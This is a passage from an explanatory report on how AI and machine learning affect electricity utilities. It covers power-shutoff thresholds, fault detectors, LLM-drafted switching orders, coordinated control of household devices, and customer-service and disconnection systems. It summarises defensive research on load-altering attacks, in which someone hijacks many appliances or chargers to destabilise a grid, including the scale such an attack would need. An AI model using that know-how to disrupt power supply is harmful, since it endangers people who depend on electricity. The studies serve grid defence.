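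| Current model, low threshold | 160 | 8 | 2 | 3,200 |
| Better model, high threshold | 8 | 5 | 5 | 160 |
| Better model, low threshold | 30 | 8 | 2 | 600 |

With the current model, lowering the threshold prevents three more fires but requires 130 more power cuts, which leave people on medical equipment without power for another 2,600 days in total. If one such day in 10,000 leads to a death, the extra cuts will cause 0.26 deaths on average. The lower threshold saves lives overall if each fire would kill one person on average. If there were only one death per 20 fires, the three fires would cause 0.15 deaths on average, so the extra cuts would cause more deaths than they prevented, though they would still save homes.

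A company with a better model still has to choose who benefits. It could prevent three more fires than it would with the current model at its high threshold, with the same number of power cuts, or it could prevent the same fires with 22 fewer cuts. The first choice helps people in the path of a fire, and the second helps people who would have lost power. They may live in different towns, because wind can carry a fire far from the line that started it.

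A utility that must pay for fire damage but not for most of the harm from power cuts has a financial reason to set the threshold too low. Regulators should therefore examine the threshold as well as the model's accuracy. Giving batteries to people who rely on medical equipment reduces the harm from a cut at any threshold. Filsinger Energy Partners reports that Chile's nationwide blackout in 2025 killed three medically dependent people.

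It is hard to learn from experience whether a threshold for shutting off power was right. After a shutoff, crews can look for branches on the line that might have caused a fire, but nobody can know whether a fire would have started. The model's future training data will also lack outcomes for the most dangerous days, because the line was off.

PG&E has some real-world data on a similar trade-off from its "fast-trip" settings, though these use conventional relays and disconnect a line only after detecting a fault. In risky weather, the relays act faster and on smaller faults. The settings can cover 46,000 miles of line serving about two million customers, and PG&E estimates that they reduce fires by 65% to 69%. But outages under these settings lasted an average of 137 minutes per affected customer in 2025, partly because crews normally inspect the line before restoring power.

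The average PG&E customer went without power for 96 minutes in 2015 and 276 minutes in 2024, excluding the days with the worst disruption. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025) links the increase to precautionary power cuts, fast-trip settings and a shift in spending from reliability to fire prevention.

In 2025, PG&E tested a tool that uses updated weather information to identify when crews can try restoring power without inspecting the line. Nine of the outages in the test lasted an average of only 21 minutes. Rain makes a fire less likely, but a fallen wire can still electrocute someone on wet ground. If the wire draws enough current, a relay will disconnect the line again, but some fallen wires draw too little.

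### Fallen wires that draw too little current

A wire lying on dry soil may draw only a few amperes because the soil resists the flow. Engineers call this a high-impedance fault. On a line with 7,200 volts between each wire and earth, a total resistance of 3,600 ohms gives a current of 2 amperes. Far less than that can kill a person if it passes through the chest, but customers on the same line may be using hundreds of amperes, so an ordinary relay can't distinguish the fault from normal demand.

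Detectors analyse the small irregularities that electrical arcs cause in the current. According to IEEE PSRC, researchers in New York State demonstrated a neural network for this in 1991, trained on more than 300 sets of data, but the method was still emerging in 2023.

PPL Electric Utilities in Pennsylvania has published unusually detailed results from a high-impedance fault detector in service. *Practical Experience With High-Impedance Fault Detection in Distribution Systems—Continued* (Kistler, Heleniak and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that learns each wire's normal pattern over 24 hours and then adapts as customers' use changes. The algorithm uses fixed calculations rather than a trained neural network, but a neural network would have to solve the same problem.

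The arc detector disconnects a line automatically only if it raises an alarm within 15 minutes after an ordinary relay trips and the equipment reconnects the line, a sequence typical of a falling wire. In other cases, the alarm goes to an operator, who waits for a second sign, such as a sudden drop in demand or a call about sparks, before disconnecting the line.

Over about three years, PPL investigated 33 known high-impedance faults. The equipment isolated 10 automatically, operators isolated 21 after alarms, and the detector missed two, a miss rate of 6%. The true rate could be higher, because PPL could count only the faults it knew about. Both misses happened where the current was too low for the detector to learn the normal pattern. Eight of the detector's 39 operations (about 21%) were false alarms, in which nobody found a high-impedance fault. One cause was foil balloons touching the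 wires.

PG&E's detectors for fallen wires caused 217 outages in 2025, and investigators judged that 45 of them, or about 21%, had probably prevented a fire. Some of the other 172 may have been responses to real faults that would not have started a fire.

Fitzgerald, Tuccillo and colleagues (2025), in *New Revealing of High-Impedance Fault Testing on Normally Loaded Distribution Feeders*, staged 22 faults on two PG&E lines that were supplying customers. Some fallen wires lay still and arced steadily, although some detection methods assume that the arc will be erratic. Tree branches could carry less than 1 ampere for many minutes before burning, and one began to catch fire after 12 minutes at 0.25 amperes. The team proposes a new method to detect this early stage and concludes that detectors in general need much more testing on real lines.

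Muhaimin, Islam and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning-Based Detectors of High Impedance Faults in Power Systems* that the current in a high-impedance fault closely resembles the effect of switching a capacitor bank, which utilities do routinely to support voltage. A detector trained only on clean laboratory recordings could therefore score well in tests but mistake this switching for a fault and cause needless outages.

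### Switching orders and worker safety

Before a crew touches a line, control-room staff write a switching order, a list of steps for disconnecting the line and keeping it disconnected. Suppose a crew has to replace an insulator between switches 12 and 14. Power can reach this section from a substation through switch 12 and from a neighbouring line through switch 14.

1. The operator has switch 12 opened.
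2. The operator has switch 14 opened.
3. The crew locks both switches open and attaches warning tags.
4. The crew tests every wire for voltage where they will work. They also check the tester on a known live source before and after.
5. The crew connects the wires to one another and to earth.
6. The operator confirms that the crew may start.

An LLM could draft this list from a network diagram and past orders. If the diagram is a week old and wrongly shows switch 14 as open, the LLM may omit step 2, leaving the line live from the other side. A second person should catch the mistake if they check the order against the current state of the network, but probably won't if they use the same old diagram.

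The voltage test in step 4 should still reveal the danger. If the crew skips it and connects a live wire to earth, the arc can burn or kill them before a relay acts. Once the earth connection is safely in place, it protects the crew if somebody closes switch 14 or a customer's generator sends power back into the line. Most of the current then flows to earth, and the relays should disconnect the supply.

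Testing and earthing are independent safeguards only if crews always do them, whether or not the switching order mentions them. If a crew treats the LLM's list as complete, a single omission could leave out both a disconnection and the test that would have revealed it was missing. A safer design uses conventional software to add the testing and earthing steps to every order. The LLM only suggests the switches, and the software checks them against live grid data.

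Restoring power needs different checks, because a voltage test can't show whether people are still touching a dead line. If two crews are working on a line and the LLM reads a message that "the crew has finished", it might draft an order to reconnect the line while the second crew is still there. Each crew leader must therefore personally confirm that everyone is clear of the line. A lock that only that crew can remove protects them better than a message does.

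Most published research on LLMs and switching concerns rerouting power, which is a different task. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* tested whether an LLM could choose up to three extra lines to open during precautionary power cuts. On a simulated grid with 118 connection points, the LLM's plans failed a detailed power-flow calculation in half of the cases before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced this to less than 10%, though a small conventional neural network failed even less often. Like eGridGPT's simulator, the power-flow calculation cannot show whether somebody is working on a line.

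AI can also check for miscommunication between operators and field workers. DISTRIBUTECH's *How a utility can use AI to identify operator-to-field-operator miscommunications* describes a trial by the research institute EPRI, the software company Datch and a large utility. The software monitors calls and alerts both people when their words don't match, for example if one says "switch 14" and the other repeats "switch 40". The organisers call the trial successful so far but don't publish how often the software misses errors or raises false alarms, and they were still working to make the alarms less sensitive.

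This is a safer use than writing orders, because if the software misses a mismatch, the operator and the field worker can still notice it. But it can't detect an error that is already in the order. If an LLM wrote "switch 40" by mistake, both people would read out the same wrong number, and the software would find no mismatch.

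## Control of customers' devices in large numbers

When power is short, a system operator can start more plants or get customers to use less. Electricity companies increasingly reduce demand with software that adjusts thermostats, car chargers and batteries in the homes of customers who agree to this in return for a payment or a cheaper tariff. A wrong command to one charger leaves one car uncharged in the morning, but the same command to every charger a company controls can disturb the whole grid.

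### Direct commands and prices

Under direct control, the company sends a signal over the internet and the device changes its setting, though the customer can usually override the change. Under price control, the company charges different prices at different hours and the customer decides when to use power, though an app or the charger often decides for them. Direct control gives a more predictable response because under price control the company has to estimate how many customers will react.

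| Device | What the company can influence | What can go wrong in the home |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Target temperature | Rooms become dangerously hot or cold |
| Water heater | When the tank heats | No hot water, or bacteria growing in a lukewarm tank |
| Vehicle charger | When and how fast the car charges | The car is not ready for an urgent trip |
| Home battery | When it charges and discharges | The battery is empty when an outage begins |
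| Solar inverter | Maximum output and reactive power | The customer loses income |

Machine learning is used mainly for prediction. If a company promises to cut demand by 50 MW from 6 to 8 pm, it has to estimate how much power its customers would otherwise have used, how many devices will be online and how many people will override the command. CrowdFlex, a project led by Britain's system operator, NESO, is collecting data to build models for making these estimates. Two companies, OVO and Ohme, ran its household trials, which NESO reports were randomised and controlled. Randomisation matters because a household that used little power during an event may have been out rather than responding to it.

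Other software then chooses which devices to control and when, using either conventional optimisation or a learned controller. Once a customer has signed up, nobody approves the individual commands, so this is closed-loop use even though it happens far from any control room.

### Three kinds of programme

Demand response is any arrangement in which customers reduce or shift their electricity use on request or in response to prices. It doesn't require AI. For example, a factory manager can take part by turning off a furnace after a phone call. A virtual power plant combines many small devices and sells their combined effect as if they were one plant. It can supply power from batteries as well as reduce demand.

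Network companies use a distributed energy resource management system, or DERMS, to track how customers' devices affect local wires and voltages. The system can also limit what those devices do. Its commands can conflict with those of a virtual power plant. When prices are high, the virtual power plant may instruct 5,000 batteries to discharge, while the DERMS instructs the ones on a sunny street to stop because the voltage there is already too high. Engineers have to decide in advance which command takes priority.

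The research firm Wood Mackenzie found that virtual power plants in North America grew from 33 GW to 37.5 GW between 2024 and 2025, according to Energy-Storage.News' *North American virtual power plants added 4.5GW of new capacity in 2024* (2025). Home devices make up only part of this capacity, so no software could switch 37.5 GW of them at once. The American Public Power Association notes that residential customers provided only 10.2% of the capacity virtual power plants offered in wholesale markets.

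Individual programmes are now reaching the size of large power plants. In a July 2025 test, more than 100,000 home batteries in California supplied an average of about 535 MW for two hours. In October 2026, Google and Voltus expanded a virtual power plant in PJM's region to more than 1 GW (Howland, 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*). The added capacity equals an estimated 3%, or slightly less, of North America's existing virtual power plant capacity (Heatmap News, 2026, *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal*). Tesla, Sunrun and Renew Home have agreed on a plan to deliver more than 16 GW (Bonner, 2026, *Tesla, Sunrun, Renew Home announce 16GW VPP framework, focus on PJM*).

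Much of this capacity is for emergencies. Howland reports that demand response in PJM earned $523.6 million in 2025, 88% of it from emergency demand response. A mistake in such a programme is therefore most likely to happen when the grid has little spare capacity.

### What 200,000 chargers can do

A typical home charger for an electric car draws 7 kW, too little for a grid operator to notice. Drivers come home at different times, so only a fraction of chargers normally run at once, but software can switch many on together. If 200,000 chargers switch on at the same time, demand jumps by 1.4 GW, more than the output of most nuclear reactors.

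The relation between lost power and frequency also works for added demand. With a nominal frequency of 50 Hz and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency of a 300 GW system would at first fall by

$$\frac{1.4 \times 50}{2 \times 4 \times 300} \approx 0.03 \text{ Hz per second}$$

On a 30 GW system, frequency would fall ten times as fast, by about 0.3 Hz per second. Relays in Britain start to shed load at 48.8 Hz. If nothing responded, the smaller system would reach that level in about 4 seconds and the larger one in about 40. Governors and batteries do respond before then, but they have very little time to do so on the smaller system.

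Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for Britain's grid operator, estimates that the country will have 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in 2035. If just 2% of their chargers switched on at the same time, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 GW. Sygensys develops charging technology, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

Local wires and transformers can overload long before the national system is at risk. A transformer that can carry 315 kW might serve 120 homes, which together use 60 kW at night. If 48 of them each charge a car at 7 kW at the same time, the load is 60 + 48 × 7 = 396 kW, or 26% above the transformer's limit. Charging the cars in two groups of 24, in turn, would keep the load at 228 kW. Spare power plants elsewhere can't help, because their power would have to come through the same transformer. An overload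 of an hour or two mainly ages the insulation, but repeated overloads can destroy the transformer, and a blown fuse cuts off the street.

The same is true of larger equipment. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) points out that lines and transformers may overload even if a country holds more fast reserve than the load an attacker could switch on or off.

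Chargers can also make a voltage problem worse. If voltage falls by 5%, a simple electric heater draws about 10% less power, which reduces the strain on the grid. A charger that holds its power constant draws about 5% more current, and that pulls the voltage down further.

### How devices synchronise without an attacker

People sometimes synchronise their electricity use without any central control. After England's World Cup semi-final in July 1990, British demand jumped by about 2,800 MW as viewers put their kettles on. Operators can prepare for a football match because they know when it ends, but they may not know that thousands of customers have left a timer on its factory setting, or that a software company has changed a timer setting overnight. NESO calls unmanaged synchronised action a "major threat to operability".

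A shared price can have the same effect. For *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) collected charging data from 96 British homes. A company scheduled each car to charge during the cheapest hours of its owner's tariff, typically between 11:30 pm and 5:30 am, without checking the state of the local network. The researchers then used the data in simulated networks of 120 and 205 homes. When more than 30% of homes had an electric car, a new peak at around 1 am exceeded the old evening peak, and at its worst it was four times as high. The cars' locations on the network made almost no difference, because the new peak came from cars charging at the same time.

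Better software can make this worse. Drivers who plug in whenever they remember spread out their demand by accident, but good optimisers given the same prices will all schedule charging for the same cheapest half-hour. Although each schedule suits its own customer, together they can strain the street's electricity supply.

Demand can also rebound after an event. Suppose 100,000 air conditioners draw 3 kW each and run half the time on a hot afternoon, for an average of 150 MW. A company raises their target temperatures, and most of them stop. Two hours later, at 8 pm, it restores the old targets. By then the houses are too warm, so nearly all the air conditioners start together, creating a new peak of almost 300 MW, about twice their usual demand.

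Even a safety setting can synchronise devices. German rules once made small solar systems disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. That was harmless while there were few of them, but by 2011 a brief rise in frequency could have switched off several gigawatts at once. Although the systems had been working correctly, Germany had to change the settings on more than 300,000 of them.

### Delays, ramps and local limits

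The cheapest remedy is a random delay. The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to wait a random time of up to 10 minutes by default, and to be able to wait up to 30. Spread over 10 minutes, the 200,000 chargers add 140 MW of demand a minute, which power plants can follow. But two million chargers would add 1.4 GW a minute. The Energy Networks Association's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?* says Britain will need another method as charging demand grows.

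A 10-minute delay also does almost nothing for the overloaded street, because the cars charge for hours and all 48 will soon be charging together. The regulations let companies change the maximum delay remotely. This is useful if 10 minutes proves too short, but a faulty update could remove the protection from many chargers at once. A minimum delay fixed inside the charger would be a more independent safeguard.

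Another remedy is a ramp limit, which makes each charger increase its power gradually. Australia's system operator, AEMO, warns that the ramp would have to be "punitive", for example five minutes, to remove the sudden steps entirely. Neither delays nor ramp limits suit a battery that must respond to a falling frequency within a second. Rules on delays need an exception for such batteries, which therefore need other protection against an error that affects them all at once.

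Local limits directly address overloading of a street's wires. Some Australian networks use "dynamic operating envelopes", which signal to devices how much capacity the local wires have at that moment. Samende and colleagues propose a version for Britain in which the network company gives each charging company a capacity band and pays it to stay within 40% to 70% of the allocation. A company that exceeds 100% may lose part of its payment, which gives it a reason to spread out charging but does not physically prevent an overload. A charger that measures its own voltage and slows down when the voltage is low would still help if the network company's software or the internet connection failed.

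### The appliance studies of 2018 and 2019

Security researchers have simulated an attacker taking over many household appliances. Their results also apply to accidents, since the grid reacts the same way whether an attacker or a faulty update switches on the devices.

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) predicted severe damage, using two models of the Polish grid and a very small model standing in for the western US grid. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) replied with a detailed model of a real North American grid that has more than 5,000 connection points and about 82 GW of demand.

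| Sudden rise in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Polish grid of 2008: 263 lines fail and 86% of demand loses power. Polish grid of 2004: one line fails, no outage | No lines newly overloaded, no load shedding |
| 10% | Polish grid of 2004: 11 lines fail and 46% of demand loses power | Relays shed 5% of load and the grid stabilises |
| 30% | Small US model: every generator disconnects | Relays shed up to 25% of load and parts of the grid run at different frequencies, but there is no total blackout |

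The two teams disagreed mainly about what happens in the first seconds and minutes. In Soltan and colleagues' Polish simulations, a line failed as soon as its flow exceeded its rating, which pushed more power onto neighbouring lines. Huang and colleagues let an overloaded line stay connected for a time that depended on the size of the overload. They also included automatic load shedding. Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully modelled this and wrote that their cascades might therefore show only the worst case.

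Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of load shedding by raising demand by 15% on the same small US model with and without it. Without load shedding, all the generators disconnected. When relays cut off 15% of the load, every generator and line stayed in service.

The grid's starting condition also mattered. On a grid that follows the N-1 rule, a 1% rise in demand should not cause a collapse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the 2008 Polish model did not meet the rule. Its lines were more heavily loaded than in the 2004 model, which survived the same rise.

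The 2019 study is the better guide to a well-run grid, but its findings are only partly reassuring. Shedding 5% of 82 GW would still disconnect about 1.4 million homes if each was using 3 kW. The simulations also assumed that protection works as intended, which it did not in Spain in 2025. They assumed that the appliances are spread evenly across the grid, but a concentration of devices in one city could overload lines that an evenly spread rise in demand would not.

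### Larger devices and faster batteries

Soltan and colleagues mostly counted air conditioners drawing 1 kW each, which can take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power. Together, 1.4 million of them would draw as much power as 200,000 chargers. Home batteries can also switch from charging to discharging, which changes the balance of supply and demand by up to twice their rated power. A company that manages devices for many customers can now reach all of those devices through one system, so a single fault there could have an effect that once required breaking into devices in many separate homes.

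Fast batteries have also improved the grid's defences. In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) simulated a sudden rise in demand on a British grid model with about 40 GW of load. Load shedding began after a rise of 1.03 GW, or 1.54 GW once they added 500 MW of fast batteries. When the larger rise came all at once, the frequency reached the shedding limit in 28 seconds, but when it came in three steps over five seconds, this took 85 seconds. The 1.03 GW threshold looks pessimistic, since Britain's operator plans for the sudden loss of a 1.2 GW nuclear reactor, so the benefit of batteries and short delays is more convincing than the exact thresholds.

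*The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) compares the capacity of Sweden's flexible devices with the largest single loss the country's grid must survive, 1,450 MW. A 2023 forecast put flexible capacity at 1,747 MW in 2025 and 8,000 MW in 2030. The paper concludes that an attack on the national grid is already feasible. But the attack would need control of most of the country's flexible capacity, and the grid has survived a larger loss. In April 2023, Sweden lost 2,130 MW of generation, and the frequency fell to 49.3 Hz but stayed above the level that triggers automatic load shedding.

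The 2030 forecast is more worrying, because the same 2,130 MW would be only about 27% of the total. But more than half of the forecast capacity is hydrogen production, so household devices would provide only part of it.

A practical limit based on the N-1 rule would prevent any single control system from switching more power than the largest loss the grid operator prepares for, so one mistake should not exceed the operator's reserves. In Sweden, the limit would be about 207,000 chargers at 7 kW each. Companies with more devices could divide them between separate control systems. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* cites earlier simulations in which dividing devices this way reduced the load shedding from a worst-case attack by up to 50%. The limit needs to be lower for batteries that can switch between charging and discharging, and for devices concentrated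 in one area.

### Heat and cold inside the home

Companies most want to turn down heating and cooling on the coldest and hottest days, when people need them most. A heatwave in British Columbia in June 2021 killed 619 people, nearly all of them indoors and most without adequate cooling. But adjusting thermostats can be safer than disconnecting homes. Cutting 1 kW from each of 150,000 homes reduces demand as much as disconnecting 50,000 homes that use 3 kW each, and everyone keeps power for lights and medical equipment.

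How long a home can safely go without heating depends on the building. In a simple model, the indoor temperature after $t$ hours is

$$T(t) = T_{\text{out}} + (T_0 - T_{\text{out}})\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $T_0$ is the starting temperature, $T_{\text{out}}$ is the temperature outside, and $\tau$ is a number of hours that is larger for homes that hold heat well. Suppose it is −10°C outside and 20°C inside when the heating stops.

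| Time without heating | Well-insulated home ($\tau$ = 50) | Draughty home ($\tau$ = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 18.8°C | 16.3°C |
| 12 hours | 13.6°C | 3.5°C |

Two hours without heating would be a nuisance in the first home and could harm a frail person in the second, which would reach freezing point after about 16 hours. A learned model can estimate $\tau$ from each thermostat's history and choose homes that cool slowly, which is better than sending everyone the same command. But the history won't show that a newborn came home yesterday, so the company also has to ask customers about their needs and make it easy for them to leave the programme.

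The customer's override is a safeguard only if it works. In August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado could not change their thermostats for several hours on a hot day because the company had declared an energy emergency. They had joined voluntarily, but many had not expected to lose control. An override also does not protect someone who is asleep or confused, or keep pipes from freezing while the owner is away.

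Heating can fail even without a remote command. In January 2016, a faulty software update drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats and left homes cold. AI did not cause this failure or the one in Colorado, but a controller that uses machine learning can fail in the same ways if it depends on the same kinds of updates and remote commands.

Thermostats should enforce their own minimum and maximum temperatures regardless of remote commands, and customers should be able to override those commands without an internet connection. If the company's signal is lost, the thermostat should return to the customer's setting after a fixed time plus a random delay, so that a server failure does not cause every heater to turn on at once.

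## Customer service, billing and disconnection

Electricity retailers use AI to answer emails, check bills and rank late payers. Most mistakes in this work cost customers money or waste their time, but some can injure people, especially if the software can cut off a customer's power through a smart meter.

### Chatbots, voice agents and drafted replies

A modern customer service chatbot works like the document search tools at nuclear plants, but draws on the retailer's procedures and the customer's account. A voice agent does the same over the phone, using speech recognition and a synthetic voice. In a more cautious setup, the LLM drafts a reply, and a staff member edits and sends it.

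Octopus Energy, the UK's largest energy supplier, began by using AI to draft customer emails. According to a company statement distributed by Publicnow (2024), its Magic Ink tool was helping to write about 35% of them. Kraken, which sells the software and recently split from Octopus, now says AI writes the first draft of 60% of emails.

A newer assistant, Arlo, sends its own replies. Octopus Energy (2026) reports that in a three-month trial Arlo handled about 8,000 emails a week, or 4% of the company's UK total, on matters such as payment dates and tariff renewals. Its replies scored 76% for customer satisfaction, against 72% for comparable replies from staff. In 2023 the chief executive had claimed a much wider lead for AI over staff, 80% to 65%, according to TheWrap's *AI Satisfies Customers Better than Human Customer Support, CEO Says*. Satisfaction scores don't measure accuracy, because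 a customer who is given the wrong end date for a cheap tariff may not notice the error until the next bill.

PG&E has given all 900 of its call-centre staff a tool that suggests answers during calls, so they no longer have to search hundreds of procedures. PG&E's *Customer at the Heart, Powered by AI* (2026) reports that calls became 4% shorter, which would save about 14 seconds on a six-minute call. PG&E also has a voice agent called Peggy, sold by PolyAI. PolyAI reports that satisfaction with outage calls rose by 22% and that Peggy "contains" 67% of calls, which normally means that they end without a transfer to staff. Containment mainly measures savings, and depending on how the company counts, it can include callers who gave up or believed a wrong answer.

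After New York's state regulator ordered utilities to list all their uses of AI, Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive (2026) that it also uses AI in customer service. None of these companies reports how often its AI answers safety questions wrongly.

### Bills, debts and customers who need help

Bill-checking software predicts each customer's electricity use from past readings and the weather, and holds back any bill that differs too much from the prediction. If a household that normally uses 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month is billed for 3,000, someone has probably added a digit. If the software misses the mistake, the harm is only financial at first, but a customer who can't pay the bill falls into debt and may be disconnected.

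Other models predict which customers will fail to pay. A company can use these predictions to offer someone a payment plan early or to disconnect them sooner, so an accurate model does not necessarily help customers. The predictions can also be unfair. If people in one district often pay late, a model may recommend larger deposits from everyone there, including those who have always paid on time.

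*Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from the British energy regulator Ofgem, warns that suppliers could infer a household's social and economic circumstances from its electricity use, which could affect its prices or access to services without the household knowing. Detailed meter readings can also reveal when people are at home. These are harms to fairness and privacy, but a privacy failure can also cause physical harm that a refund can't remedy, for example if a chatbot gives a violent man his former partner's new address.

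AI can also help British companies find customers for their Priority Services Registers, which list people who need extra help, for example because they use medical equipment at home. A model could search emails and call transcripts for mentions of an oxygen machine and suggest adding the customer to the register. Ofgem cautions that people who don't use digital services may be poorly represented in the training data.

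Such a model is useful if it only adds people to the register, but dangerous if the company assumes it can safely disconnect everyone the model didn't flag. Octopus has a milder version of this problem. It says Arlo never handles vulnerable customers, but it can keep them away from Arlo only if it already knows they are vulnerable or recognises the signs in an email.

### Accusing customers of theft

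People steal electricity by tampering with a meter or wiring around it. This can expose live wires and start fires, so detecting theft can prevent injuries as well as financial losses. One method compares the energy a street's transformer delivers with the total recorded by the meters it supplies. If the transformer delivers 1,000 kWh in a day and the meters record 900, the wires may have lost 30 kWh as heat, leaving 70 kWh unexplained. A machine-learning model then flags homes whose use has changed suspiciously.

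Suppose a company has a million customers, and 1% of them steal electricity. If its model flags 80% of the thieves and 3% of the honest customers, it flags 8,000 thieves and 29,700 honest customers, so only 21% of the flagged customers are stealing. The honest customers may have been flagged because they installed solar panels, replaced an old freezer or had a child leave home.

The model would look much better in a typical research test. One widely used set of Chinese meter data covers 42,372 customers, of whom 3,615, or 8.5%, are labelled as thieves. With that share of thieves, 71% of the customers the model flagged would be thieves. A company that relied on this result would expect far fewer false accusations than the model would produce in practice.

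If inspectors visit every flagged home and wrongly report tampering at 2% of the 29,700 homes with honest customers, the company will accuse 594 innocent customers. If it disconnects people based on the model's flags alone, it will cut off all 29,700. Even a correct finding of tampering doesn't prove that the current customer did it, because a previous tenant may have altered the meter.

Electricity companies rarely publish how many of the customers they flagged turned out to be honest. There is a well-documented warning from Michigan's unemployment agency, which used software to detect fraudulent claims between 2013 and 2015. A later state review found that 93% of about 22,000 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. It also overturned 44% of the findings in which staff had played some part. The software followed fixed rules and judged benefit claims, so these rates don't apply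 to meter data. They do suggest that having an employee review a computer's accusation is much weaker protection than an inspection that gathers new evidence.

### Wrong advice about a danger

Customers contact electricity companies about emergencies as well as bills, and a chatbot that controls nothing can still tell someone to do something fatal.

| Customer's situation | Dangerous answer | Safer advice |
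|---|---|---|
| A wire is on the ground and the street is dark | The wire is dead, so you can move it | Stay at least 10 metres away and treat it as live |
| The house smells of gas | Turn on a fan and look for the leak | Leave without touching any switches, then call the gas emergency line |
| A family needs a generator during an outage | Run it in the garage with the door open | Run it outdoors, at least 6 metres from doors and windows |

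A light switch can make a spark that ignites gas, and generator exhaust contains carbon monoxide, which people can't smell. When account data correctly show an outage at an address, an LLM can easily conclude, wrongly, that the wire outside carries no current. Automatic equipment may switch the line back on while the customer is touching the wire.

The best remedy is to keep the LLM from writing these answers. When a message suggests danger, conventional software can show fixed instructions written by safety staff and connect the customer to a person. This fails if the software doesn't recognise the danger, for example when a customer reports only "something humming by the fence".

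A wrong estimate of when power will return can also be dangerous. A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to about a third of San Francisco. *PG&E Pressed at San Francisco Hearing Over December Blackout, Vows Operational Reforms*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that PG&E executives blamed an AI tool for inaccurate restoration times and promised a team that could quickly override it. It doesn't link the errors to any injury, but someone whose ventilator battery lasts four hours might stay at home after hearing that power will be back in two. Companies should tell such customers the latest plausible time as well as the most likely one, as they should during precautionary power cuts.

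### Urgent calls in the wrong queue

Utilities also use AI to sort reports during storms. Trico Electric Cooperative in Arizona uses a system to help staff sort information from customers, meters and SCADA before they send crews, according to Electric Energy Online (2026).

Suppose 10,000 people call during a storm, and 50 of them report a fallen wire or another immediate danger. A voice agent that recognises 96% of those 50 calls will put the other two in the routine queue. Those two callers may think a crew is on its way and stop warning their neighbours.

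Having no AI voice agent could be worse. Call Center Times, in an article that favours AI, reports that customers of DTE Energy in Michigan abandoned nearly 44% of their calls before reaching anyone during the winter storms of 2023. At that rate, 22 of the 50 urgent callers would give up. Some would try again or call the emergency services, but more dangers would probably still go unreported than with the voice agent.

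A keypad option for emergencies could catch some of the calls that the voice agent misses. A caller who presses 1 to report a fallen wire goes straight to the urgent queue, even if the AI would have misclassified the call. PG&E promotes its voice agent, Peggy, by saying that the days of pressing numbers "are soon to be over". Callers may well prefer to speak freely, but the company would be wise to keep the keypad option for emergencies.

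### From an unpaid bill to an open switch

Many smart meters contain a switch that can disconnect the home. A disconnection for debt might go like this.

1. The billing system records that a payment is overdue.
2. The company sends reminders and a formal notice, then waits for the period the law requires.
3. Staff or software look for reasons not to disconnect, such as a disputed bill, medical equipment or a ban during extreme weather.
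4. An employee or a program approves the disconnection.
5. Separate meter-control software creates a command for that meter, adds a digital signature and sends it over a radio or mobile network.
6. The meter checks the signature, opens the switch and reports back.

The billing decision (steps 1 to 4) usually takes weeks, while the last two steps can take less than a minute. The digital signature proves that an authorised system sent the command, but a mistaken command from the right company also has a valid signature.

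Before remote switches, a technician had to visit the home and might have noticed a baby or an oxygen machine, but this was never a dependable safeguard. In May 2007 a contractor disconnected the Auckland home of Folole Muliaga, who used an oxygen machine, over an unpaid bill, and she died within hours. In September 2018 Stephanie Pullman, aged 72, died in the heat at her home in Arizona after the electricity company cut off the supply over a debt of $51. AI played no part in either death.

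Remote switches also let companies restore power in minutes. Restoring it without warning could start a fire if someone has left a cooker on, so British smart meters can require the customer to press a button first. The central network that carries commands to British meters can hold back an unusually large batch of them. This is good protection against a program that disconnects 10,000 homes by mistake, but it doesn't prevent a single disconnection at the wrong address.

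British suppliers rarely disconnect people for debt. More often they move them to prepayment, where the supply stops when the credit runs out. If the customer has a smart meter, the supplier can make this change remotely. In May 2025, after a review of customers forced onto prepayment in 2022 and early 2023, Ofgem announced that eight suppliers would provide £18.6 million in compensation and cancelled debt. People made those decisions, but software trained on the same records could learn to repeat them.

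### Answering questions or changing accounts

An AI agent that can change accounts and order disconnections is riskier than a chatbot that explains tariffs, so the common view that AI in customer service is low-risk is right only for the chatbot.

| | Chatbot that can only answer | Agent that can order a disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Physical change | None unless the customer acts on the answer | The home loses power |
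| Approval | The customer decides whether to follow the advice | Perhaps nobody |
| Time to correct a mistake | Until the customer acts | Perhaps less than a minute |
| Independent safeguard | Fixed emergency instructions | Checks outside the agent, if the company has them |
| Homes affected | Those of customers who ask similar questions | Any the agent can reach |

Vendors already advertise AI agents that carry out customer requests as well as answer questions. ASAPP's *GenerativeAgent® for utilities services* describes an agent that verifies a customer's identity, orders credit checks and helps start or stop service. destinationCRM's *Teneo.ai Launches AI Agents for Utilities* describes another that automates requests to start, stop or transfer service. Neither source shows that any utility lets an agent cut off power by opening a meter's switch without further checks.

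Requests to stop service need more caution than they seem to, because they can bypass the protections for people in debt. No bill is overdue, so there may be no reminders, waiting period or winter ban on disconnection. Suppose the tenant of flat 14B is moving out and asks the AI agent to end the service on Friday. The agent mishears and selects 14D, so on Friday the power goes off for a man who uses an oxygen machine. The account is in his daughter's name, and nobody has told the company about his illness. An angry former partner could deliberately cause the same result by impersonating the account holder.

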